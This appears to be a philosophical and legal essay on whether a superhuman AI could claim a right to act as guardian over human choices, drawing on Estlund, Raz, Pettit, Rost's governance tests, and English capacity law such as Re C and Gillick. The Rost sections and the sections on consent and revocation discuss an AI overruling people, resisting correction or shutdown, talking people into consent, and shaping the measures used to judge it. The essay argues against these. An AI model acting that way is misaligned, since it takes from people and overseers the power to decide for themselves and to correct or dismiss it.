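### Estlund on experts and bosses

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out three premises in the argument for rule by the knowledgeable: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Dahl mainly disputes that such an elite exists. The philosopher David Estlund disputes that those who know should rule, so his objection still applies when the elite is a superhuman mind.

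Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, uses *authority* to mean the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. He calls inferring authority from superior knowledge the *expert/boss fallacy*, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, also rejects the inference, without denying that some people know better than others.

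Estlund uses religion to show why superior knowledge doesn't give a right to rule. If one religion were true and knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, its followers could rule everyone else, including those who had no idea it was true. Estlund thinks the others' doubt blocks this claim to rule. He requires a justification for political power to be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view, which includes many mistaken views but not crazy or vicious ones. A racist's objection to equality therefore doesn't count, but an atheist's objection to rule based on Catholic doctrine does, even if the pope is right about God.

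If a superhuman mind had made nearly perfect forecasts for fifty years, it would be unreasonable to doubt its grasp of the facts, but easier to have reasonable doubts about its values. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund discusses giving educated people more votes. Researchers can correct for known traits that go with education and might distort moral judgement, such as class and race, but he says people could still reasonably worry about traits that nobody has identified. They would have more to worry about with a superhuman mind, since nobody knows what other traits come with that kind of intelligence.

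But Estlund's acceptability requirement would no longer rule out government by a superhuman mind if the mind gave such good evidence of its values that only a crazy person could doubt them. Its defenders would still have to explain why knowing better gives it a right to rule, but they would have met his main objection.

Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund, however, thinks democratic laws bind people because the procedure is better than chance at finding good answers and is acceptable to all qualified points of view, not because the majority has the numbers. He points out that tossing a coin is as fair as voting, yet nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. If a properly run trial convicts a man, the jailer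 may not release him just because the jailer thinks the verdict is wrong. Estlund holds that, within limits, this is so even if the jailer is right. A superhuman mind in a democracy would often be in the jailer's position.

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends giving more political power to people who know more, but he agrees with Estlund about the fallacy. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he says a nutritionist may not force anyone to follow a diet, however good it is for them. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", and argues that voters' incompetence can justify restricting their political role. If the standard were superhuman, this argument might deny every human the vote. But a case for taking power from bad voters doesn't establish who should have it instead. The woman's savings also give her no power over anyone else, so Brennan's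 nutritionist example is a reason to leave her account alone.

### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers the best case for a superhuman mind's right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his *service conception* as the view that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. They don't have to understand how it reached its decisions, but they must be able to assess its track record.

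For example, the woman has good reason to pay the tax she owes. Let *p* be how often she gets it right by herself, and *q* how often she would get it right by following instructions. The instructions have a claim to authority over her when

*q* > *p*.

This is the comparative view with no margin, applied to one subject at a time. A superhuman mind would easily meet its standard for tax, and probably for building regulations and drug safety too.

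The mind's authority over her savings is harder to justify, because her reasons include her wish to try. If the mind takes that wish seriously, it may serve her best by telling her to go ahead. Raz also limited his theory to matters in which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This *independence condition* plausibly leaves the choice of a husband to her, and it may also leave her free to risk her own money on a friend's restaurant. But people disagree about which decisions it leaves to the individual, and a would-be guardian would count fewer than the woman would.

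Rost sees another difficulty in the need for a track record. People judge a central bank by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise. A superhuman authority might change the world so much that this comparison became impossible, and it could predict and influence the measures people used to judge it. People could look for better measures, but the authority might be the only one able to tell whether those were better.

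### Pettit and the kind master

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as *non-domination*. One agent dominates another if it has an unchecked capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not it ever does. A slave whose kind master lets him live as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, a superhuman mind dominates a woman if it could lock her bank account whenever it chose and nobody could stop it, even if it never touches her money.

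This objection holds however kind and accurate the mind is. But it applies equally to a mind that claims no right to rule and only gives advice, if that mind has the power to do more than advise. Pettit's account therefore explains what is wrong with the woman's position better than it explains what would be wrong with overruling her.

Pettit's view also suggests restraining the mind rather than asking it to be respectful. He holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally. The woman's neighbour is strong enough to hurt her, but police and courts restrain him. The mind would need restraints too, such as a banking system it couldn't enter, though that would do little if it could talk the bank manager into anything.

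### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, combines these and other theories into six tests. He applies them to a superintelligence with much less authority than a guardian. It has a limited task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions can override it, its mandate comes up for renewal, and it honestly tries to do its job.

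One of the tests, *corrigibility*, is whether people can correct the authority or shut it down. Another, *subsidiarity*, is whether power stays at the lowest level that can use it effectively.

| Test | Human institution Rost compares | Problem with a superintelligence | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending | Citizens can't follow its reasons, even with full access to them | Needs new theory |
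| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations or rely on sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | It may be able to resist correction | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | The gap in ability gives it unchecked power | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments' power to object to EU proposals | It does everything better, so its task keeps growing | Open to better design |
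| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Open to better design |

Rost counts the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning that they would occur however people built the authority. He thinks institutional design might repair the failures of resilience and subsidiarity, because several superintelligences could check one another and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the task. He doesn't think design can repair the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. The verdict on legitimacy depends on a distinction between *opacity*, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, and *incomprehensibility*, where they could see all of it and still not follow it, so better tools wouldn't help.

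The tests also stop being independent of one another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether it met its inflation target, and they can question or replace its governor. If overseers can't evaluate a superintelligence at all, they lose most of these checks at once.

Rost concludes that theories of government have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly the same cognitive architecture. Nobody had to state the assumption because it had always been true.

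Rost is right that several theories need the ruled to be able to judge their rulers, but "parity of architecture" seems the wrong way to describe that requirement. A toddler has the same kind of brain as a prime minister but can't hold one to account. Judging a result is also often much easier than producing it. Someone who could never have made a key can tell whether it opens the door. People could therefore check a superhuman mind that cured diseases, since they would see the patients recover, but perhaps not one that was carrying out a fifty-year plan for the economy. Overseers need to meet a threshold of competence for the particular task of checking, rather than match the mind they oversee. Rost comes close to this view when he suggests restricting such an authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

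The two remaining failures also may not require new theory. On Pettit's account, if citizens can't check the mind, it already dominates them. Only someone who hopes to justify the arrangement anyway needs new theory.

Rost considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests taken from democratic thought. He answers that human institutions get varied results on these tests. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a mind defined as beyond human understanding could ever pass a test that requires humans to understand it. His paper is more useful for showing which checks would fail together, and why, than for its final score.

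### Conservatorship for the human race

In American law, a conservatorship gives someone control over the affairs of a person whom a judge has found unable to manage them. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a well-meaning artificial general intelligence that places all of humanity under a conservatorship. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule under a conservatorship that lasted from 2008 to 2021. Krook thinks the case shows how disempowering it is to have someone else make every decision, even in one's own interest.

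Krook writes that the machine would be "entirely justified" because humans would make worse decisions. The legal analogy doesn't support this comparative view. A judge asks whether a person is unable to manage, not whether somebody else would manage better. Krook mentions that Spears kept touring and performing complicated routines while others ran her life. If that seems odd, it is because she appeared so capable, and her father's ability compared with hers has little to do with it.

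Krook himself doesn't want the conservatorship. He believes that nothing could compensate people for losing their autonomy, so they face a "catch-22" in which they must give up either their freedom or better results. In his example, a self-driving car is so good at preventing harm that it refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. But the dilemma is real only where people can't benefit from the machine's knowledge without obeying it. Here, the car could tell her the risk and then drive her to the party.

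Krook is more persuasive about how people might gradually become wards. If people let machines decide what they eat, whom they date and where they work, they may lose the skill of deciding. Wikler worried that the world would become too hard for people's abilities, but here the abilities themselves decline. Krook cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The workers were describing their own habits, so the survey doesn't show that anyone lost an ability. If people did lose the skill, the machine would have helped cause the incompetence it used to justify taking over. It would then owe people practice at making decisions before it could claim to be their guardian. Dahl similarly says that when citizens of a democracy know too little, the only satisfactory remedy is to teach them.

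The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that trying to make machines safe could lead to guardianship. Humans treat one another and other creatures badly, so a powerful machine that merely copied human behaviour would be dangerous, and people should want machines that are ethically better than they are. But such machines might discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group, and humans could end up in a "well-curated moral zoo" without noticing their confinement. Price and Vold add that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always a bad thing, and give the abolition of slavery as an example.

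But slave owners harmed other people, whereas the woman is risking only her own money. A machine that stopped people from wronging each other would need authority to do so, as police do, but it wouldn't be treating anyone as a ward. Price and Vold also say that machines with general intelligence will need "moral authority". If they mean reliable moral judgement, that may well be necessary for safety. But if they mean a right to enforce that judgement, Estlund's question about the boss applies.

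### Who could certify the guardian

Dahl points out that societies presume adults can judge their own good, and require an independent finding, usually by a court, before setting that presumption aside. The finding would not be independent if only the would-be guardian could make it. Estlund opens his book by quoting Mill, who thought the wiser of two people had a claim to more weight, but that "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is".

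Appointing a guardian for the woman would require establishing both that she is incompetent and that the mind is fit to take over. On the threshold view, ordinary people can settle whether she is competent. A judge can ask her what the forecast means and why she wants to go ahead, and can follow her answers without superhuman ability. On the comparative view, someone must also measure how far the mind exceeds her, and perhaps only the mind could do that. The threshold view therefore has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on any theory of respect, because people can apply its standard without asking the party that stands to gain power.

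The mind's own fitness is harder to establish. People can check its forecasts against events, but good forecasts don't prove good intentions, just as an accountant who never makes an arithmetical mistake may still be stealing. According to Shaveko's *The democracy and substantive justice*, Dahl argued that only the people themselves can identify an elite. Shaveko objects that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. That is surely true, but it doesn't give everyone else a way to identify those people.

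If a second superhuman mind audited the first, somebody would still have to certify the auditor, and two minds built in the same way might share the same faults. Rival minds would be more useful if they had to expose each other's mistakes in terms that humans could check.

### Consent and revocation

People can hire an adviser without a certificate, but their consent doesn't cover anyone else. If nine million people voted to put themselves under the mind's guardianship and the woman voted against, their votes would not make her its ward. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a representative democracy can itself produce rule by more able people, without being open to the usual objections to rule by experts. Voters could perhaps elect a superhuman mind in the same way, but it would have only the powers of its office. A finance minister, for example, may not run the woman's bank account just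 because most voters want him to.

Accepting the mind's help wouldn't make her a ward either. Estlund rejects Locke's idea that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, since the point of requiring consent is to let a person decide whether to be under an authority. But he also asks whether, just as threats make consent void, some conditions might make a *refusal* void, leaving people as bound as if they had agreed. The mind could argue that refusing a perfect guardian is such a case. If a refusal were void merely because it was unwise, however, no refusal would protect anyone from an expert, and this would repeat the expert/boss fallacy of treating expertise as authority.

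Consent is also hard to reconcile with the reason for having a guardian. People who can judge their own good don't need a guardian, and it is doubtful that people who can't judge it could validly agree to one. The argument is not conclusive, because someone who can't do accounts may still be able to choose a good accountant. A more practical worry is that a mind able to talk almost anybody into almost anything would get people's consent whether or not it deserved it.

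If people can revoke a ruler's power, it matters less whether they were right to grant it. Rome's constitution limited a dictator to six months, and Rost recalls that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, once he had dealt with the crisis. But a Roman dictator lived among people who could punish him for staying. Rost argues that a right to dismiss a superintelligence is of little use unless the people who hold it can exercise it with the abilities they have. A power that lapses unless people renew it comes closest to meeting this condition, because they can end it by doing nothing.

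The mind would still have to give up its power when the time came, either because it wanted to or because people could make it. Rost says nobody has yet shown how to force a system that capable to give up power, but he leaves open that it might conclude for itself that accepting correction is the best way to govern. People would also have to be able to manage without it, so human banks and courts would need to keep working while it ruled.

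If all this could be arranged, the population would have an agent rather than a guardian, because the people would keep the final say. That might still not be enough for the woman, because a majority could renew the mind's power over her savings every year against her will. She needs her own right to end the arrangement. With that right, she could take back her account and invest in the restaurant, and the mind could advise her but no longer overrule her.

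## How the law decides who may decide

Competent adults in England and Wales already have a similar right against human guardians. The main statute, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, covers most decisions about the care, medical treatment and property of people who may be unable to decide for themselves. Parliament wrote it for human doctors, relatives and judges. But even a human surgeon knows far more about gangrene than her patients do, so the law has had to settle whether knowing more than someone is enough to justify deciding for them.

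### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

Anyone dealing with an adult must start by assuming that she has *capacity*, the law's term for competence. They may not conclude otherwise until they have taken all practicable steps to help her decide, and an unwise decision isn't enough by itself to show that she can't. If the question reaches a court, whoever claims that she lacks capacity has to show that this is more likely than not. The claim has two parts:

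1. She is unable to do at least one of four things: understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate what she has decided.
2. The cause is an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in the way it functions.

The standard is fairly low. A person understands the information if she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures, and she may pass even if she retains it only briefly. The official notes to the Act call the test "functional" because it looks at the process of deciding. The Law Commission, whose 1995 report led to the Act, had also considered a *status* test, which would disqualify everyone in some category, and an *outcome* test, which would disqualify people whose decisions the assessor disagreed with.

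Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin point out in *Risk and Capacity* that at least three of the four abilities come in degrees, yet the law recognises no grey area between having capacity and lacking it. The Act therefore sets a threshold, which is applied to one decision at a time. The test does not cover whether somebody else would decide better. Others may decide what would be best for a person only after she has failed it.

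Parliament has not changed the wording of the principles since 2005, and the four abilities were still the test in the version of section 3 current to 13 August 2026.

Judges use older tests for some purposes, such as deciding whether a contract is valid, but a guardian who wanted control of the woman's savings would need to satisfy the Act. She can explain the forecast, remember it and say why she would rather try and fail. A superhuman mind might reply that no human being properly weighs the ten thousand variables that affect a restaurant. Even if a judge accepted that, the mind would still have to show that an impairment was the cause. A healthy human brain isn't impaired because a better one exists, just as a healthy human leg isn't impaired because horses run faster. This protection depends on comparing her with other human beings. If people began to compare brains with superhuman minds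 instead, every adult would count as impaired and so meet the second condition.

### Re C

The best-known English case, *Re C*, is older than the Act. Mr Justice Thorpe decided it in October 1993, and the law reports published it in 1994. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a case note, describes the facts and the medical evidence.

C was 68 and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, with chronic paranoid schizophrenia. When gangrene developed in his foot, a surgeon thought he would die very soon without an amputation below the knee, and put his chance of survival with more conservative treatment at 15 per cent at best. C replied that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, which averted the immediate danger. But the hospital refused to promise never to amputate, so he asked the High Court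 for an order forbidding it.

C's own psychiatrist was sure that C couldn't decide for himself, but an outside psychiatrist disagreed. He found that C could take in and retain the information, although it was unclear whether illness, ordinary conviction or both explained why C didn't believe he might soon die. Thorpe preferred the outside psychiatrist's evidence. He held that although C's illness reduced his general capacity, nobody had shown that C didn't "sufficiently understand the nature, purpose and effects" of the treatment. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), the order barred the hospital from amputating then or later without C's express written consent.

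Thorpe asked only whether C's own understanding was sufficient. The surgeon took the same position and refused to operate without C's consent, however wrong he might think the choice. Nobody suggested that C knew as much about gangrene as the surgeon, and on the comparative view that gap would have been a reason to operate.

C survived, but the ruling doesn't depend on whether the doctors were wrong. The judge could have reached the same conclusion about a patient who was certain to die, provided the patient understood that.

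The case is weaker evidence for the threshold view than it first appears, for two reasons. The outside psychiatrist weighed the need to preserve life against C's autonomy, and gave autonomy less weight the more impaired a patient was, which is close to the scaling view and doesn't use a threshold. Both approaches happened to favour C. The surgeon's advantage was also limited to surgery, whereas a superhuman mind would surpass the woman in almost everything. One large gap in expertise didn't count in C's case, and Thorpe's test wouldn't count a larger one either, but no court has had to apply the test to a gap of that kind.

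Later judges have been at least as firm. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a Court of Protection judge said that every capable adult has an absolute right to refuse treatment, however unwise the refusal and whatever its consequences, and need not justify the decision to anyone.

Judges can still use a threshold to reach the result they think kindest. *The Right to Choose* notes that in every comparable case since *F v West Berkshire*, a few years earlier, the courts had found the patient unable to decide. This is partly because only doubtful cases get to court. But one of them, *Re T* (1992), concerned a woman with apparently normal intelligence and no mental illness, who had signed a refusal of blood transfusions under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could lawfully give her blood. *The Right to Choose* considers that decision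 morally justifiable, but suggests that the court preferred paternalism to autonomy in a borderline case.

### What happens below the line

When a person lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests, and must consider her past and present wishes, her values and the chance that she will regain capacity. The decision-maker must also consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

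According to University Hospital Southampton, Mr B failed the test that C passed because he couldn't weigh the evidence about his infected foot. But the judge went to meet him, learned of his "fierce independence", his religious beliefs and his year-long opposition to amputation, and decided that operating against his will would not be in his best interests. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and gangrene in her fingers and toes also opposed surgery, and the court allowed it. English law therefore weighs welfare against a person's wishes only when the person falls below the threshold, and either can prevail.

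The Act also lets people choose a substitute in advance, through a *lasting power of attorney*. A competent adult can cancel it at any time, and an attorney may make decisions about her personal welfare only when she can't make them herself or the attorney reasonably believes she can't. The attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over or, for property and money only, a trust corporation. The woman therefore couldn't currently appoint an artificial mind. If Parliament changed that rule alone, she could appoint an artificial mind to take over if she developed dementia, but she still couldn't use a lasting power of attorney to give it permanent charge of her health while she was well.

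A June 2026 ruling loosened the protection of people who lack capacity. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* (2026) explains that the court held that someone without the capacity to decide where to live may still validly consent to restrictive care arrangements by showing that she is content with them. The state then isn't depriving her of liberty, so the safeguards for people deprived of liberty don't apply. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers in England, says the Mental Capacity Act's requirements haven't changed and that this kind of consent doesn't count as consent to treatment. According to Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* (2026), the government intends to publish more guidance but hasn't announced plans for new legislation.

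There are good reasons to accept a resident's word that she is content. But a rule of doing so is safe only if the person who benefits from her contentment has limited power to produce it.

### Birthdays and Gillick

The law combines tests of ability with fixed ages for young people. Nobody may use the Act's powers to decide about the care of a child under 16, and a person must be at least 18 to make a lasting power of attorney. Parents normally decide for children under 16, but they can lose that authority under a different test.

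That test comes from *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered whether a doctor could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. The judges held, by three to two, that a child under 16 could have the capacity to consent. Lord Scarman said this depended on "sufficient understanding and intelligence" rather than on any age fixed by judges. The MDU, which advises doctors on legal matters, tells them to assess each child individually for each decision, so a child may be competent to accept a vaccination but not heart surgery.

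*Gillick* is hard to reconcile with the comparative view. A mother may be far wiser than her fifteen-year-old daughter, and may remain so for another thirty years. On Lord Scarman's account, her right to decide for her daughter still yields once the daughter understands enough.

But a competent teenager doesn't have the same right to decide as a competent adult. In 1992 the Court of Appeal approved treatment for a sixteen-year-old with anorexia who had refused it, and held that a court may override even a competent minor's refusal. This is hard to explain on a pure threshold view, but it fits Franklin-Hall's view that a capable adolescent is still at a stage of life when others may restrict her.

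Fixed ages are crude, because they stop some sensible fifteen-year-olds from deciding for themselves and let some reckless adults do so. But they are predictable and easy to apply, since a birth certificate settles the matter without anyone examining how a person thinks. An official who dislikes a woman's plans also can't deny her adult status once she turns 18. The *Gillick* test fits individuals better, but it depends on the judgment of whoever applies it, and a doctor who disapproves of a girl's choice may decide that she hasn't understood it. The law also presumes that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, while a child under 16 has to convince the doctor.

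The woman in the savings example benefits from both methods. Her age gives her the presumption of capacity, and her understanding would defeat any attempt to remove it. A superhuman mind wouldn't need age as a rough guide to ability, but an age threshold also means that most people never have to pass a test set by someone more powerful.

### The sliding scale

In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". *Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock 1986) had already given this idea its best-known defence. Allen Buchanan thinks the threshold for competence should vary with the seriousness of the decision, though he recognises only one threshold for the moral status of persons.

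The philosopher Dan Brock and he reason that assessments of competence serve two values, a person's self-determination and her well-being. An assessor can make two corresponding mistakes, by overruling someone who was able to decide or by letting someone who wasn't able come to harm. The more harm a choice could do, the worse the second mistake becomes, so assessors should demand more ability. If *h* is the expected harm of following the person's choice, she is competent when

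*c* ≥ *t(h)*,

where *t(h)* rises with *h*.

Unlike Wikler's task-relative threshold, which rises with the difficulty of the task, Buchanan and Brock's can rise when the task is no harder but a mistake would have worse consequences.

As a consequence, a patient might be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, which troubles many readers. For example, taking a safe antibiotic that would cure a dangerous infection is low-risk, while refusing it is high-risk. Mark Wicclair, an American bioethicist, finds this asymmetry odd because both answers require the patient to compare the same two options. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, similarly treat competence as the ability to make a *kind* of decision, which depends on the relevant information and not on which option the person picks.

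Wicclair also objects that a standard of competence should concern the process of deciding, while this one depends on the result. An assessor who thinks a choice disastrous will demand more ability from the person who made it, and can keep demanding more until that person fails. The legal scholar Elyn Saks asked, "who is to define harm?" C thought that losing a foot was worse than death. An assessor who shared that belief would have set a lower standard for his refusal than one who didn't.

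Defenders of the scale reply that a bad outcome is never enough on its own, since the person must also fall short in understanding or reasoning. They add that doctors usually recommend what is good for their patients, so a refusal is a reasonable prompt to look more closely. Kim and Berens (2023) defend the scale in full in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, after what they say is nearly five decades of argument. A refusal is a good reason to assess the person more carefully, but not to apply a higher standard. As for the first reply, nobody understands perfectly, so anyone would fall short of a high enough standard.

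### When the assessor foresees more

Under the scale, whether a person counts as competent depends partly on how much harm her assessor can foresee. In the invented scores used earlier, let the threshold be *t(h)* = 60 + *h*/2, where *h* is the expected harm, and let the woman's competence again be 100. A human adviser considers the money she may lose and puts the expected harm at 40, so the threshold is 80 and she passes. A superhuman mind foresees the same loss, but also the end of a friendship and an illness six years later that she won't be able to afford to treat privately. It puts the expected harm at 100, which raises the threshold to 110, and she fails, though neither she nor the restaurant has changed.

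Better foresight can also lower the threshold for competence. In *Re C*, Thorpe rejected the evidence of C's own psychiatrist partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the risk of death. Her belief that C was about to die had influenced her view of his capacity, and a better forecaster would have judged him more leniently. A superhuman mind would find more adults incompetent only if people underestimate risks more often than they exaggerate them. That seems likely for investments, marriages and careers, where an early mistake can cause trouble for decades, but less likely for flying, which many people fear more than they should.

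This could happen even if the mind were unbiased. Human assessors may let their own values affect their judgments, and training can partly correct that. But even if the mind's forecast were perfectly accurate by the woman's own values, the scale would still base a finding about her competence on knowledge about restaurants. It would count her as less competent each time somebody learned something new about the risks she was taking.

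Shipsides and colleagues argue that English law avoids most of this. They separate three things that might rise with risk.

| What rises with the risk | If someone wants to invest nearly all her savings | Its place in English law |
|---|---|---|
| The ability required | She must understand and weigh matters better than she would for a small sum | Judges endorsed it in the 1990s, but the Act contains no such rule |
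| The evidence required | A court needs clearer proof of her abilities | Ruled out in court, since the House of Lords insisted in 2008 on one civil standard of proof |
| The effort put into the assessment | The assessor spends more time and consults experts | Accepted, with support from the European Court of Human Rights |

The Law Commission first repeated Lord Donaldson's idea, then reported "some difficulty" with it. The Commission came to think that decisions vary in how much there is to understand. The Act reflects this by counting the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of each option as relevant information. Shipsides and colleagues imagine two men with identical head injuries and identical abilities. A wants to put a sliver of his savings into a risky investment, and B nearly all of his. Only B has to understand what a loss would do to his ability to pay for future care, so A may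 have capacity when B does not, although the assessor holds both to the same standard. This approach also avoids Wicclair's odd patient, because the options are the same whether a person says yes or no.

It is an improvement, but the amount of information is an imperfect proxy for risk. C's choice was extremely risky, yet he could state it in one sentence. The word "foreseeable" also brings back the earlier problem, because if whatever a superhuman mind can foresee is reasonably foreseeable, the woman may have to take in thousands of consequences before she can decide about anything.

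The rest of the Act resolves this by requiring the mind to explain in a way that suits her, and the Law Commission's draft asked only that she grasp the information "in broad terms". Shipsides and colleagues note that lawyers worried about negligence push doctors to tell patients more, while the law of capacity pushes them to cut the explanation down to what matters most. A mind that foresaw everything would have far more to leave out, but it should also be much better at choosing what to say. For example, it could tell her, "You will very probably lose the money, and later you will need it for your health", which is short enough for anyone.

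### Article 12 and support without a threshold

All of this assumes that some people may lose the right to decide. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others" in all aspects of life. *Legal capacity* means the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law will enforce. States must also give people with disabilities the support they need to use this capacity.

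In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that poor decision-making skills, real or supposed, never justify taking away someone's legal capacity. Like the Law Commission, it rejected status tests and outcome tests, but it also rejected functional tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act. It objected that officials apply functional tests to people with disabilities in a discriminatory way, and that assessors claim to know the inner workings of another person's mind and then withdraw a basic right on that basis. The committee wants to replace guardians with *supported decision-making*, in which helpers explain options, interpret what someone is trying to say and carry out her choices. If nobody can discover what she wants even after serious efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view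 of her best interests.

The second complaint resembles Carter's argument for opacity, but the committee applies it to everyone, not only to people above a minimum as Carter does. The committee's version is attractive for the woman because it leaves no threshold for a superhuman mind to raise.

The first complaint helps her less, because it concerns equality. The second part of the English test, the impairment condition, singles out people with disabilities, and a reformer could end the discrimination by deleting it. Everyone would then be tested for the four abilities on the same terms. But that condition also stops the mind from questioning the judgement of healthy adults. Deleting it while keeping the rest of the test would treat the woman and a neighbour with a learning disability equally, but would leave both more exposed.

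Critics of the committee point to people whom support can't help in time. In *Arskaya v Ukraine*, a patient with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused treatment that might have saved him. His doctors accepted the refusals without questioning whether he could decide rationally, and he died. The European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated his right to life. A supporter of the committee could say that the doctors should have tried harder to communicate with him. But if he had kept refusing, they would still have had to choose between respecting his refusal and trying to save his life, even if they called one option an "interpretation of his will".

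That phrase would be risky if a superhuman mind applied it. The mind might understand the woman's will better than any human could, and might argue that deep down she wants security. She could fairly reply that the committee allows interpretation only as a last resort, for people whose wishes nobody can discover, and that she has stated hers.

Any supporter may drift from helping someone decide to deciding for her, as *Re T* illustrates. The patient's mother was close to her, shared her background and helped her decide, and the court concluded that her refusal of treatment was not really her own. A much cleverer supporter can do this without either of them noticing. Support schemes therefore need to be judged by whether people make choices their supporters dislike, as well as by whether those people are satisfied with the help.

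English law has adopted part of the committee's programme but kept the threshold. It requires all practicable steps to help a person decide before she can be found to lack capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) points out that the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would extend this duty to assisted dying, because it relies directly on the Act, and considers what that means for people with learning disabilities. Their cases are hard for everyone in this debate, since refusing to help such a patient understand the option would exclude her because of her disability, but few people would be comfortable coaching her until she passed the capacity test.

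This duty, like the duty to simplify Wikler's hard world, would require more of a superhuman mind than of a busy hospital, because the mind could try many more explanations.

### A workable line

English practice is good evidence that people can apply a competence threshold. Judges have done so since *Re C* without comparing people's intelligence, and C was allowed to refuse the amputation of his leg although every doctor involved knew more medicine than he did. The law also works for the vast number of decisions that never reach a judge. Nurses and relatives are generally protected from liability for helping someone if they take reasonable steps to check whether the person has capacity, and reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the help is in the person's best interests. This protection keeps the law usable, but it relies on many quick judgements whose accuracy has to be assessed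 separately.

None of this makes the threshold morally right. Ease of administration doesn't justify a rule, since a ban on marriage before forty would be even easier to administer. Parliament chose its test for a society in which everyone had a human mind, and it could choose another. But *Re C* and *Gillick* show that judges used a threshold long before anyone had to worry about superhuman minds, so philosophers didn't invent it to keep such minds from overruling us. In both cases the judges protected people's decisions from those who knew better, even though a mistake could have led to a man's death or a girl's pregnancy.

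## What tests of decision-making competence have found

Judges and nurses have to classify each person as competent or not, however decision-making ability is distributed. Psychologists who measure that ability could find any of three patterns. In a *step*, ability jumps, so few people are in the middle. In a *plateau*, it rises gradually and then levels off. In a *slope*, it keeps rising and has no natural stopping place. A step would suit the threshold view best, because judges could put the threshold at the jump instead of having to choose a point on a slope.

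### Children and adolescents

Weithorn and Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, tested 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 against four legal standards of competence. The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding and reasoning about the treatment information, but their stated preferences were as reasonable as the older participants', so an assessor who looked only at what people chose would have missed the difference.

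The study included nobody between 9 and 14, so it can't show whether the change is sudden. With only 96 people spread over four ages, it could also have missed a modest difference between 14-year-olds and adults. Ethicists have nevertheless relied heavily on such research. In *Ethical challenges in assessing adolescents' decision-making capacity*, Diekema complains that their traditional approach rests on studies about 35 years old, including one that found adult-like cognitive ability at 14. He thinks minors should not be free to make decisions that we wouldn't let a parent make for them.

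Hein and colleagues studied children facing real decisions about whether to join research. *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* reports that they enrolled 161 patients aged 6 to 18 at hospitals in three Dutch cities. Each was eligible for a research project, such as a drug trial or an observational study. In a fifteen-to-twenty-minute interview called the MacCAT-CR, an interviewer explained the project and assessed the patient's understanding, appreciation, reasoning and ability to express a choice. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites a review of 23 instruments for adults, which found the most empirical support for the MacCAT-CR and its sister version for treatment decisions.

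*Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* reports that children younger than 9.6 years were probably not competent and those older than 11.2 probably were, with an unclear zone between. The verdict changes within about nineteen months, but it can change this quickly even if the underlying ability grows slowly, because it changes when the ability crosses a threshold. The article describes counting a child as competent or incompetent as a normative judgement that research can inform.

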